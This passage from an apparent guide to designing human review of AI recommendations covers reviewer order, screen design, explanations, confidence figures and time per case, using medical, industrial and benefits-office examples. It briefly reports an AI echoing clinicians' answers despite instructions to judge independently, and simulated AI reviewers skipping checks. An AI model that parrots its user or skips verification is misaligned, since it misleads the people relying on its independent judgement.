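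Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with them. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could revise those answers after reading its reply.

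The doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Judging first also took longer, at 723 seconds per case instead of 631 among those who followed the instructions.

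This trial provides little evidence about catching errors, because the AI's own answers scored 87% and a doctor who adopted them all would have done very well. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and it could not reliably detect differences much smaller than 10 points.

It did reveal a fault in the usual way of judging first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, and in 3% when the AI did. The AI had seen the doctor's answers and was repeating them, despite instructions to work independently. Doctors may take this agreement as confirmation, and would then be counting their own opinion twice. An office that wants reviewers to judge first should therefore keep their answers from the AI until it has produced its own.

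### The failing heart-sound detector

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judging first with an AI that got worse during the experiment. They recruited 48 people, whom they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw the waveform of each, and classified it as normal or abnormal. An AI offered its own classification, and participants were told that it had been 96% accurate in tests.

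The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI classified 90% of the first block correctly, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

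Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. So participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block, and in the last they overrode many of its wrong answers but accepted many others. Judging first made no difference overall, but in the last block the people who judged first were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%).

Because one group had recorded its own answers, Schlicker and colleagues could see how these participants would have done without the AI. Their unaided accuracy did not fall over the four blocks, and from the second block on it was higher than their accuracy with the AI. They could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart, but they gave up correct answers after the AI contradicted them.

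Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the number rose to 18. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The people who judged first lost confidence in their own initial answers faster than they lost trust in the AI, although these answers were as good as before.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. This would be understandable at the start but badly wrong by the end. To see why, suppose a participant is right 80% of the time when working alone, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. The table shows how often she and the AI would disagree, and how often she would be the one who is right.

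| AI's accuracy | Cases in which they disagree | Disagreements in which the participant is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 22% | 14% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% |
| 60% | 44% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 100% |

When she disagrees with a 96% accurate AI, she should nearly always accept its answer. By the second block she should usually keep her own, but the only clue in the answers is that she and the AI disagree much more often than before. Nobody told the participants to count disagreements, and few people would do so in their heads while listening to heart sounds.

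The result counts against the idea that judging first protects against a failing AI, but it is weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The gap in the last block is about one recording in ten, and each group had only 24 people. The averages and spreads in the paper give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for this gap. The people who judged first had also classified every recording twice, so they may have been more tired by then. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so it is unclear whether the pictures or the AI's wrong answers caused the difference.

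Other features of the experiment limit how far its result applies to a hospital or a benefits office. Participants had no patient to examine or further tests to consult, whereas a caseworker can open the payslip. An AI that drops from 90% to zero within 40 cases is also unusual. On the other hand, participants had no ringing phones or queue of patients, and Schlicker and colleagues expect real conditions to make the task harder. More experienced doctors did no better, so the large share of students probably does not explain the result.

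### When judging first is worth the time

An office should not make every reviewer judge first in the hope that this will stop them from following wrong advice. The evidence for that effect is mixed, and judging first takes a lot of staff time. An extra minute on each of the 400 daily recommendations in the invented benefits office would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. Reviewers under that much pressure might also start entering the first answer that comes to mind instead of judging the case.

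Having reviewers judge first makes more sense on a random sample, as a way of monitoring the AI. In the version of the office where the AI gets 5% of its recommendations wrong, suppose reviewers working alone get 10% wrong, independently of the AI. They would then disagree with it in 14% of cases, or about 6 in a daily sample of 40. If a fault pushed the AI's error rate to 30%, they would disagree in 34%, or about 14 in 40. A manager could notice this within a day or two without knowing which answers were right. Counting overrides can also reveal a fault, but only if reviewers keep their own answers, and many people in the heart-sound experiment did not. Reviewers' first answers show the disagreement even if they then switch to the AI's answer.

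The office has to count disagreements for the reviewers, because a reviewer who sees only one cannot know whether it is routine or a sign that the system is broken. A manager with the whole day's figures can spot a problem and tell everyone to stop relying on the AI until somebody has looked into it.

Judging first is also useful where the rules leave room for choice, such as how to average irregular wages, because no later check will show that either option was wrong. It also suits decisions that do serious harm when wrong and are rare enough that an extra minute doesn't matter. Schlicker and colleagues add that answering without help may preserve people's diagnostic skill, though they did not test this.

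Having reviewers judge first helps less when they have much less relevant knowledge than the AI and no source of information that it lacks. Their first answers will mostly be worse than the AI's, and asking for them may only encourage false overrides. The office would do better to give its reviewers access to the original documents.

Where reviewers judge first, an office should study the cases in which they changed their answer to match the AI's. For some of these, an appeal or a later check will show which answer was right. Everett and colleagues made this comparison for the diagnosis and next steps, and found that doctors' scores rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI and fell in 12. An office with a similar balance has good reason to keep showing reviewers the AI's advice. If an office finds more changes for the worse than for the better, it should find out which kinds of case they occur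 in and let reviewers decide those without seeing the recommendation.

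## Design the screen the reviewer works from

Most reviewers never meet the person or examine the thing the AI is judging. They work from a screen, and whoever designs it decides which facts they see and which they have to look for in another system. Control-room engineers learnt how much this matters from accidents in which operators misjudged the plant's condition because of what their displays showed.

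### A valve light and a level gauge

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. Its indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

The emergency pumps would have prevented the damage to the reactor core, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The control room displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, which together meant that the water was turning to steam, but no instrument combined the two. The operators had to combine the readings while more than 100 alarms were going off.

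The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of a valve-position indicator among the root causes, because knowing that a valve was commanded to close is no adequate substitute for knowing its position. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake of interfering with the emergency pumps.

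The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes how workers restarting a 170-foot tower fed liquid into it for three hours without removing any. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. About 16 minutes before the explosion, it showed a level of 7.9 feet and falling, when the true level was 158 feet.

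The operator at the control board had reasons to believe the gauge. He expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and he took its silence as confirmation. The sight glass, a window for checking the liquid directly, was too dirty to see through. He could still have compared the flow into the tower with the flow out, but the two figures were on different screens, the computer did not calculate the difference, and the written procedure did not tell him to compare them.

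The CSB attributes the accident to the display and other factors. The operator was also running two other units, his supervisor had left for a family emergency, and the level had gone past the gauge's range in 15 of the last 19 startups. But investigators had already found a similar display at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, after a 1994 explosion. The British safety regulator then recommended that control systems show an overview of the whole process and, where appropriate, a balance of what goes in and what comes out.

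The screen for AI review should show the state of the world and the source evidence, not only the system's account of what it did. "Payslips checked" is equivalent to the valve light. "Two reminders sent", in the invented case of the man who missed his appointments, is too, because it records that the office's computer sent the reminders, not whether a man in hospital received them. "No problems found" resembles the silent alarm if it also appears when a check has failed to run.

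The evidence on the screen should not all depend on one reading, because that reading may be faulty. The flow figures at Texas City were valuable because they did not come from the level gauge. A benefits screen likewise needs at least one fact that the AI did not produce, such as the wage on the original payslip.

### What nuclear regulators ask of a display

*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) is the current guidance that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses to assess control rooms. The new edition made only minor changes to the section on information displays. In the 2020 edition, the NRC already asked designers to distinguish the actual status of equipment from what the controls had commanded. The table applies this and four other guidelines to the benefits office.

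| Control-room guideline | On the benefits office's screen |
|---|---|
| Distinguish actual status from commanded status | "Reminder sent, delivery not confirmed" |
| Put information that people must compare close together | The income the AI used, next to the wage on the payslip |
| Leave no conversions or sums to the user | The difference between the two, already calculated |
| Let users see how the system produced a summary figure | The entries and the rule behind the recommendation |
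| Show how current the information is | The date of the latest bank statement in the file |

The NRC also distinguishes two kinds of summary display. An integral display combines several measurements into one symbol and hides the measurements. A configural display combines them into a shape but keeps each one visible, so an operator can see that something is wrong and which measurement is responsible. A risk score by itself is an integral display, so a reviewer who sees only a score of 87 can agree or disagree with it but can't check the measurements behind it.

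According to the guidance, signs of trouble need to stand out most in highly reliable automated systems, because people may not investigate a system that seldom fails. This point is particularly relevant to AI. However, the guidelines are for trained operators watching physical equipment, and nobody has shown that following all of them helps a benefits reviewer catch more errors. Experiments with AI have tested individual design choices.

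### Explanations can help or mislead

Explanations can make experts more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants judged images of moles with only an AI's prediction and with both a prediction and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanation (P = 0.013). More experienced dermatologists gained no more or less than the others.

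The format of the AI's output can also affect reviewers' accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each read 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed a diagnosis. Some had no AI help. The others saw a language model's diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, and the comparison of several diagnoses helped less.

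Overall accuracy can rise even as reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study by Xu and colleagues that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its answers in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

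If both figures are percentage points, the gain and the loss cancel out for an AI that is right 62% of the time, since 0.62 × 13 is about the same as 0.38 × 21. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would gain about 11 points overall but do worse when the AI is wrong, and those are the cases an office employs a reviewer to catch. An office that tests explanations should therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs.

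The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, and the effect was stronger when the answer came with an explanation.

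Expertise does not always protect people. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. The results may differ because clinicians have less to check an explanation against when choosing an antidepressant than when looking at a patch of skin, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

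Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked without AI, one saw only the AI's recommendations to pass or reject, and one saw recommendations with written rationales. Both groups with AI made better choices than the group without it, as judged by later expert assessments. The rationales made evaluators agree with the AI more often, but those who read them chose no better than those who saw only recommendations.

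### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest that such results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain by it. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than redoing the task. It should make little difference if it is as hard to follow as the task is to do, or if the task was easy anyway.

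The experiments mostly used mazes, where a simulated AI suggested which exit was correct. Following a highlighted path through a long maze takes much less effort than solving it, and people can see at once if the path runs through a wall. On hard mazes, participants who saw this kind of explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's choice. On easy mazes, explanations made no clear difference. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

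A simplified calculation shows what this means for an office. Let e be the share of recommendations the reviewer believes are wrong, and B what an uncaught error costs the reviewer in extra work and trouble. Let V be the cost of checking and D the cost of doing the case again from scratch. Suppose that checking always finds an error, and that the reviewer then redoes the case. Accepting without a check costs eB on average, checking costs V + eD, and redoing every case costs D. The reviewer has a reason to check if

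V + eD < eB and V + eD < D

Suppose that in the invented benefits office, redoing a case takes 6 minutes, an uncaught error is as bad for the reviewer as losing 40 minutes, and the reviewer believes 5% of recommendations are wrong. Accepting recommendations unchecked then loses the reviewer an average of 2 minutes per case, and checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.7 minutes. If the payslip is in another system and a check takes 3 minutes, the reviewer saves effort by clicking "approve". A screen that puts the payslip next to the recommendation might cut the check to 1 minute and make it worthwhile.

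If the AI improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, a check has to take less than about 20 seconds to be worthwhile for the reviewer. B includes only the harm to the reviewer from missing an error, not the harm to the woman who loses her housing payment. If nothing happens to reviewers who miss errors, B is zero and no screen gives a purely self-interested reviewer a reason to check. Most caseworkers are not purely self-interested, but the calculation shows how much the office relies on their conscience.

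The newer experiments support part of this account. It explains why physicians, who can quickly check a claim about a rash, coped better than laypeople with wrong explanations of skin conditions. It also fits the finding that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists, who could compare each step with the image, although the reasoning may have helped only by making correct answers more convincing.

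But it does not account for the harm explanations sometimes do. With explanations, the evaluators agreed with the AI more often and the clinicians chose worse treatments. If the only problem were that checking takes too long, they should have ignored the explanations and done as well as with the answer alone. The likely reason is that an explanation can also make people believe the AI is right. In the invented example, suppose the explanation that cuts checking to 1 minute also convinces the reviewer that only 2% of recommendations are wrong. The reviewer then expects accepting to take 0.8 minutes on average and checking to take 1.12, and so stops checking.

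An explanation should make it easier for the reviewer to compare the answer with the evidence, which a readable explanation doesn't necessarily do. "The claimant has regular earnings above the limit" takes three seconds to read but gives the reviewer nothing to check. "Wage of 600 received on 9 April, treated as monthly income" takes a little longer, but the reviewer can check it against one line of one bank statement.

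### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are the most direct way to make checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

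A link to a source helps only if the reviewer opens it and the document supports the claim. A reviewer who never opens it may even trust the claim more because a source seems to support it. The office should therefore show the relevant passage of the original next to each claim, with a link to the full document for context. If the AI has no source for a claim, the screen should leave that space blank so the reviewer can see that the source is missing. This will not reveal a document that the AI left out altogether, so the reviewer also needs a list or a checklist.

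The finding on contradictions suggests that software should leave them visible, because a clash between two sentences warns the reviewer of a possible error. Having a second AI polish the explanation could remove that warning. The office can also look for contradictions by having the software compare the AI's figures with those in the documents and highlight any that differ. It should use ordinary code for this where it can, since a second language model might repeat the first one's mistake.

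### Confidence figures

Many systems display the AI's confidence as a percentage next to each recommendation. This figure is useful if it shows which cases need attention. Suppose the invented office's AI gives 300 of its 400 daily recommendations a confidence of 98% and the other 100 a confidence of 86%, and that both figures are accurate. As in the earlier examples, the reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct recommendations.

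| Displayed confidence | Recommendations | Wrong | Errors caught | False overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 300 | 6 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 86% | 100 | 14 | 7 | 1.7 |

The reviewer adds errors in the first group and removes them in the second, so the office can use the figures, like the irregular wages in the earlier example, to choose which cases to review.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested how people use a displayed confidence score in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants guessed whether people earned more than a certain income. They appropriately followed the AI more when its confidence was high than when it was low, but seeing the score did not make their decisions more accurate overall. A reviewer benefits from knowing that the AI is unsure only if they have a better way to decide the case, and these participants had little information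 of their own.

A confidence figure also comes from the system itself. An AI that was never given the hospital letter can report 98% confidence that the man had no excuse, and a fault that makes its answers less accurate may leave its confidence unchanged. A measured error rate is better, such as "Of the last 100 recommendations of this kind, 14 turned out to be wrong". The office has to get this figure from appeals and checks on a random sample, and keep it up to date.

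### Buttons and reasons

Buttons can favour one answer before the reviewer has read anything. The EDPS warns that even the colours used to display a decision can incline people to accept it hastily, though it cites no experiment on this. The best-known evidence on defaults is *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003), which asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

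A default may influence caseworkers less than people answering a hypothetical question, because caseworkers apply rules and so presumably have firmer grounds for a decision. But removing the default takes almost no effort. "Accept" and "reject" should be the same size and colour and take the same number of clicks, with neither selected in advance. The screen should also offer a third choice, such as "ask the claimant", so that a reviewer who lacks a document doesn't have to guess.

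When one answer takes extra work, the other acts like a default, as in the Polish job centres, where only an override needed a reason. An office can correct this by requiring a reason for both accepting and rejecting. There seems to be no good experiment on that exact rule. The nearest is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

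Free text is a poor way to collect the reasons. Reviewers in a hurry will paste the same sentence into every case or borrow the AI's argument, as most of the analysts in the farming trial did. The office could instead ask them to click on the entry in the original document that decided the case. If this takes 20 seconds, it adds two hours and 13 minutes a day over 400 cases, so the office may want to require it only where errors are common or serious. The requirement should apply to both answers, and the software must never fill in the reason for the reviewer.

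### The benefits office's screen, before and after

In the invented office, the old screen for the case of the woman with the late wage shows "STOP PAYMENT" in large letters at the top, with a risk score of 87. Underneath is a fluent two-sentence explanation that she has regular earnings and no longer qualifies. A line at the bottom reads "All documents processed". The "approve" button is green and already selected, so pressing Enter closes the case and opens the next one. The "reject" button is grey and leads to a form with a compulsory text box. To see the payslip, the reviewer has to log in to another system and search for the woman's name.

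The new screen opens with the question to decide, whether her housing payment should continue. The AI's recommendation appears in ordinary type. Two rows of figures for February, March and April appear below it. The first row shows the income the AI assumed, 600 in each month. The second shows the wages that reached her bank account, 0, 0 and 600. The rows end with their totals, 1,800 and 600, and the software has highlighted the difference of 1,200. The relevant part of the payslip appears next to the April figure and gives January as the month she worked and 9 April as the date of payment.

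A short note gives the number of similar recommendations that turned out to be wrong and the date of the count. Another identifies the latest bank statement in the file, so the reviewer can see whether May's is missing. Three buttons of the same size are labelled "stop", "continue" and "ask the claimant", and none is selected. The reviewer has to click on the entry that decides the case before "stop" and "continue" become active.

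The office should test both screens on closed cases before it switches, because plausible features can have no effect, as happened when Skitka's students were shown the word "Verify". It should also measure how long a check takes on each screen.

Suppose the reviewer clicks the January date and chooses "continue". The screen then shows "Instruction sent, not yet confirmed". It changes to "Payment active" only when the payment system confirms that the money will go out.

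## Set the time per case and the number of cases

With the new screen, a reviewer in the invented benefits office can compare a wage with a payslip in about a minute. A proper review takes longer, because the reviewer also has to look for missing documents, work out which rule applies and sometimes phone the claimant. If a proper review takes 12 minutes on average, the office's 400 daily recommendations need 80 hours of review a day. Each reviewer can spend seven hours a day on review, so the office needs 12 reviewers but has only two.

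In those 14 hours, the reviewers can spend 2.1 minutes on each of the 400 cases, or they can spend the full 12 minutes on 70 cases and let the other 330 recommendations take effect without review. An office that hires two reviewers and promises to check every case has chosen 2.1 minutes per case, even if nobody calculated that figure.

### Seventy careful reviews or 400 quick ones

As in the earlier version of the office, 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong. Assume that a full review catches 80% of errors, up from 50% in earlier examples, because the reviewer has time to search the file. Seventy cases picked at random contain 3.5 errors on average, and the reviewers catch about 3. If software instead flags the 70 most doubtful cases, and those contain 12, or 60%, of the day's errors, the reviewers catch about 10. The table also includes false overrides, at 2% of correct recommendations,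 and two guesses at how well people review with 2.1 minutes per case.

| What the two reviewers do | Errors caught | False overrides | Errors left at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 random cases, 12 minutes each | 2.8 | 1.3 | 18.5 |
| 70 flagged cases, 12 minutes each | 9.6 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
| All 400 cases, catching 50% of errors | 10 | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| All 400 cases, catching 30% of errors | 6 | 7.6 | 21.6 |

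Quick reviewers who catch half of all errors find slightly more than careful reviewers who check only flagged cases. But they also review 380 correct recommendations instead of 58, and wrongly override more of them. To end up with as few wrong decisions, counting both missed errors and false overrides, they would have to match the careful reviewers' 80% catch rate in about a sixth of the time per case. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false override, a 54% catch rate would be enough.

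The office can measure what share of errors a quick review catches by timing its reviewers on closed cases. It also needs to know what share of the errors are in the flagged cases. If the 70 flagged cases contained only 30% of the errors, careful review of them would catch about 5 errors a day, and a quick review of every case would catch more if it found even a quarter of all the errors.

Checking times can also vary widely around the 12-minute average. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research done with AI, points out that the length of an output doesn't show how long it will take to check. A short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to check. In the benefits office, 350 cases might take 8 minutes each and the other 50 might take 40, which also averages 12. A target of 12 minutes per case would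 then be more than enough for most files but far too short for the ones most likely to need a person.

### Errors the AI is confident about

The flag leaves 8 errors a day among the 330 cases that nobody opens. If the software flags cases where the AI reports low confidence, these will be the errors it made with high confidence. The case of the man whose hospital letter the AI never read is a likely example.

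People may also find the AI's confident errors harder to catch. In an experiment reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020), people recruited online predicted whether school students would pass a course. They had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. People working without the AI were right 61.8% of the time in cases where it was wrong and unsure, but only 29.8% of the time where it was wrong and confident. This supports spending review time on cases where the AI is unsure, because people can do more good there. It also means that reviewing the confident cases would not remove all the errors in them.

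The same experiment tested whether it helps to give reviewers more time for doubtful cases and less for the rest. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, while others had about 17.5 seconds for every case. Overall accuracy was 61–62% either way. On cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people with the extra time did better only if the screen also showed the AI's confidence (43.8% correct, against 36–38% in the other groups with AI). Those whose time varied without explanation seemed to grow suspicious of the AI in general, and disagreed with it more when its confidence was high. An office that flags cases should therefore tell reviewers why it flagged each one.

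A flag can use signs other than confidence, such as irregular wages, a document the AI could not read, or a decision that takes money away. The office should also keep some time for unflagged cases. If reviewers pick 10 of their 70 cases at random from the unflagged ones, they will see about 5 of the confident errors in a month of 20 working days. That is too few to protect the people concerned, but it gives the office a rough idea of what its flag misses.

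Even with a good flag, 330 people a day get a decision that no person has checked. If the law or the office's own promise requires reviewers to check every case, the office has to hire more reviewers or issue fewer recommendations.

### How people save time

Whether 2.1 minutes is enough depends on what reviewers skip when they hurry. In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave 47 people between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction and planted some wrong AI answers that the participants knew enough to reject. People rejected 48% of the planted answers with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. They disagreed with the AI's other answers about a tenth of the time however long they had, so the extra time helped them catch the planted errors without making them disagree more in general.

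Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found a seemingly opposite result in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Those with more time for this last step followed the AI more often.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people in a hurry keep whatever answer they have first, which would reconcile the two findings. People who see the AI's answer first save time by deferring to it, while people who have already answered save time by ignoring it. In a benefits office, deferring to the AI lets its errors through, and ignoring it wastes good advice.

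Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared both orders in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They had 316 people online use a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, some with countdown clocks on the screen and some without. The AI suggested the best medicine about 60% of the time. In the table, a bad suggestion is any medicine other than the best, and an acceptable medicine that was not the best gets half marks for accuracy.

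| | Seconds per case, without and with clocks | Bad suggestions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion first | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% | 77%, 74% |
| Own answer first | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% | 79%, 76% |
| No AI | 86, 44 | – | 66%, 51% |

In the first row, the clocks nearly halved the time per case and lowered accuracy by three points, but the share of bad suggestions people accepted rose from 41% to 59%. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would be pleased and would miss that rise. Judging first limited the damage, but people who did so needed 14 seconds more per case when the clocks were running.

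In another experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. After people had worked with a clock, they kept about the same pace when it was off. The sessions were short and used puzzles, but an office that relaxes its targets after a busy month should check whether its reviewers have slowed down again.

### What newer studies add

Hurried people tend to keep their first answer, but there is an exception. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People decided whether the photos showed the same person, saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. This is probably because the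 time limit applied to viewing the faces and not to weighing the advice, and people who had barely seen the faces had little reason to defend their first answer. People with the system's help were still less accurate than the system alone, and wrong verdicts made them less accurate than they had been unaided.

Professionals may cope better with time pressure, though the evidence is thin. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. They did this once alone and, two weeks later, with an AI. For half the images they had a 10-second countdown. Wrong advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and the same number without it. Those errors were larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points from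 the truth, compared with 19.4), but 38 errors are too few to be sure of the difference. On average, the AI improved the estimates with or without the countdown.

A countdown also differs from the time pressure pathologists face at work. In an earlier report of this experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) noted that real pathologists have a pile of specimens to get through. They can take longer over one case and hurry through the next, which a countdown does not allow.

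When delay is dangerous, time pressure can be a reason to show people the AI's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 trauma clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians decided correctly more often with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, although some recommendations were wrong. A benefits office rarely faces this urgency, since it can usually keep paying someone for another day.

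In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision. People who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes helped those who began alone a lot and the others very little. Writing an essay is different from checking a recommendation, but an office that pays for 12-minute reviews should probably have its reviewers open the documents before they read the AI's answer.

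Reviewers also have to believe that checking is worthwhile. In a simulation in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where the reviewers seem to have been AI models, some were told that drafts had an error rate of 3% when it was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of drafts. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figures through. By the simulation's time estimates, the misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of work later. People may respond differently, but an office could easily mislead its reviewers in the same way by publishing an old accuracy figure, and then count the quick reviews as a saving.

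### Insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for hurried review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it and sent mismatches to a doctor, who could sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

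Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that nobody went without care because the check took place after treatment. These replies are relevant to how much harm the system did, although a patient whose claim is refused may still have to pay the bill. They do not show what the doctors contributed. The doctors' signatures added nothing if the sorting was so reliable that no case needed medical judgement, and 1.2 seconds was too short for any case that did.

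### A thousand targets in a day

The role of hurried review in the American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is much harder to determine. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped the military hit over 1,000 targets within 24 hours. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Officials quoted in the press have blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

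Palantir says that nothing shows its software was at fault. The system reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams can work at once and analysts may have examined some targets long before the war. To work out the review time, one would need to know how many people reviewed targets, for how long, and with what information. If the intelligence was out of date, extra minutes would have helped only if the reviewers had used them to consult a newer source.

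### Alarms at Milford Haven

Process plants had to deal with this problem decades ago, because a control system can produce alarms faster than anyone can read them. The standard example is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, which also involved the poor displays described earlier. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds (*The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, 1997). The plant's designers had given 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose which to read.

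In 1999, EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, published limits on alarm rates in a guide called *Alarm Systems*. During normal operation, an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and one every five minutes is manageable. One every two minutes is probably too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. An operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after something goes wrong.

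The two benefits reviewers get a new case every 2.1 minutes, close to the rate that EEMUA considers too demanding. The comparison is loose because EEMUA's limits are rules of thumb for operators who also have a plant to run, and nobody has shown that the limits suit caseworkers. The more useful lesson is that the industry limited how many alarms reach an operator instead of asking operators to read faster. Designers are supposed to remove alarms that need no response and reserve high priority for a small share of the rest.

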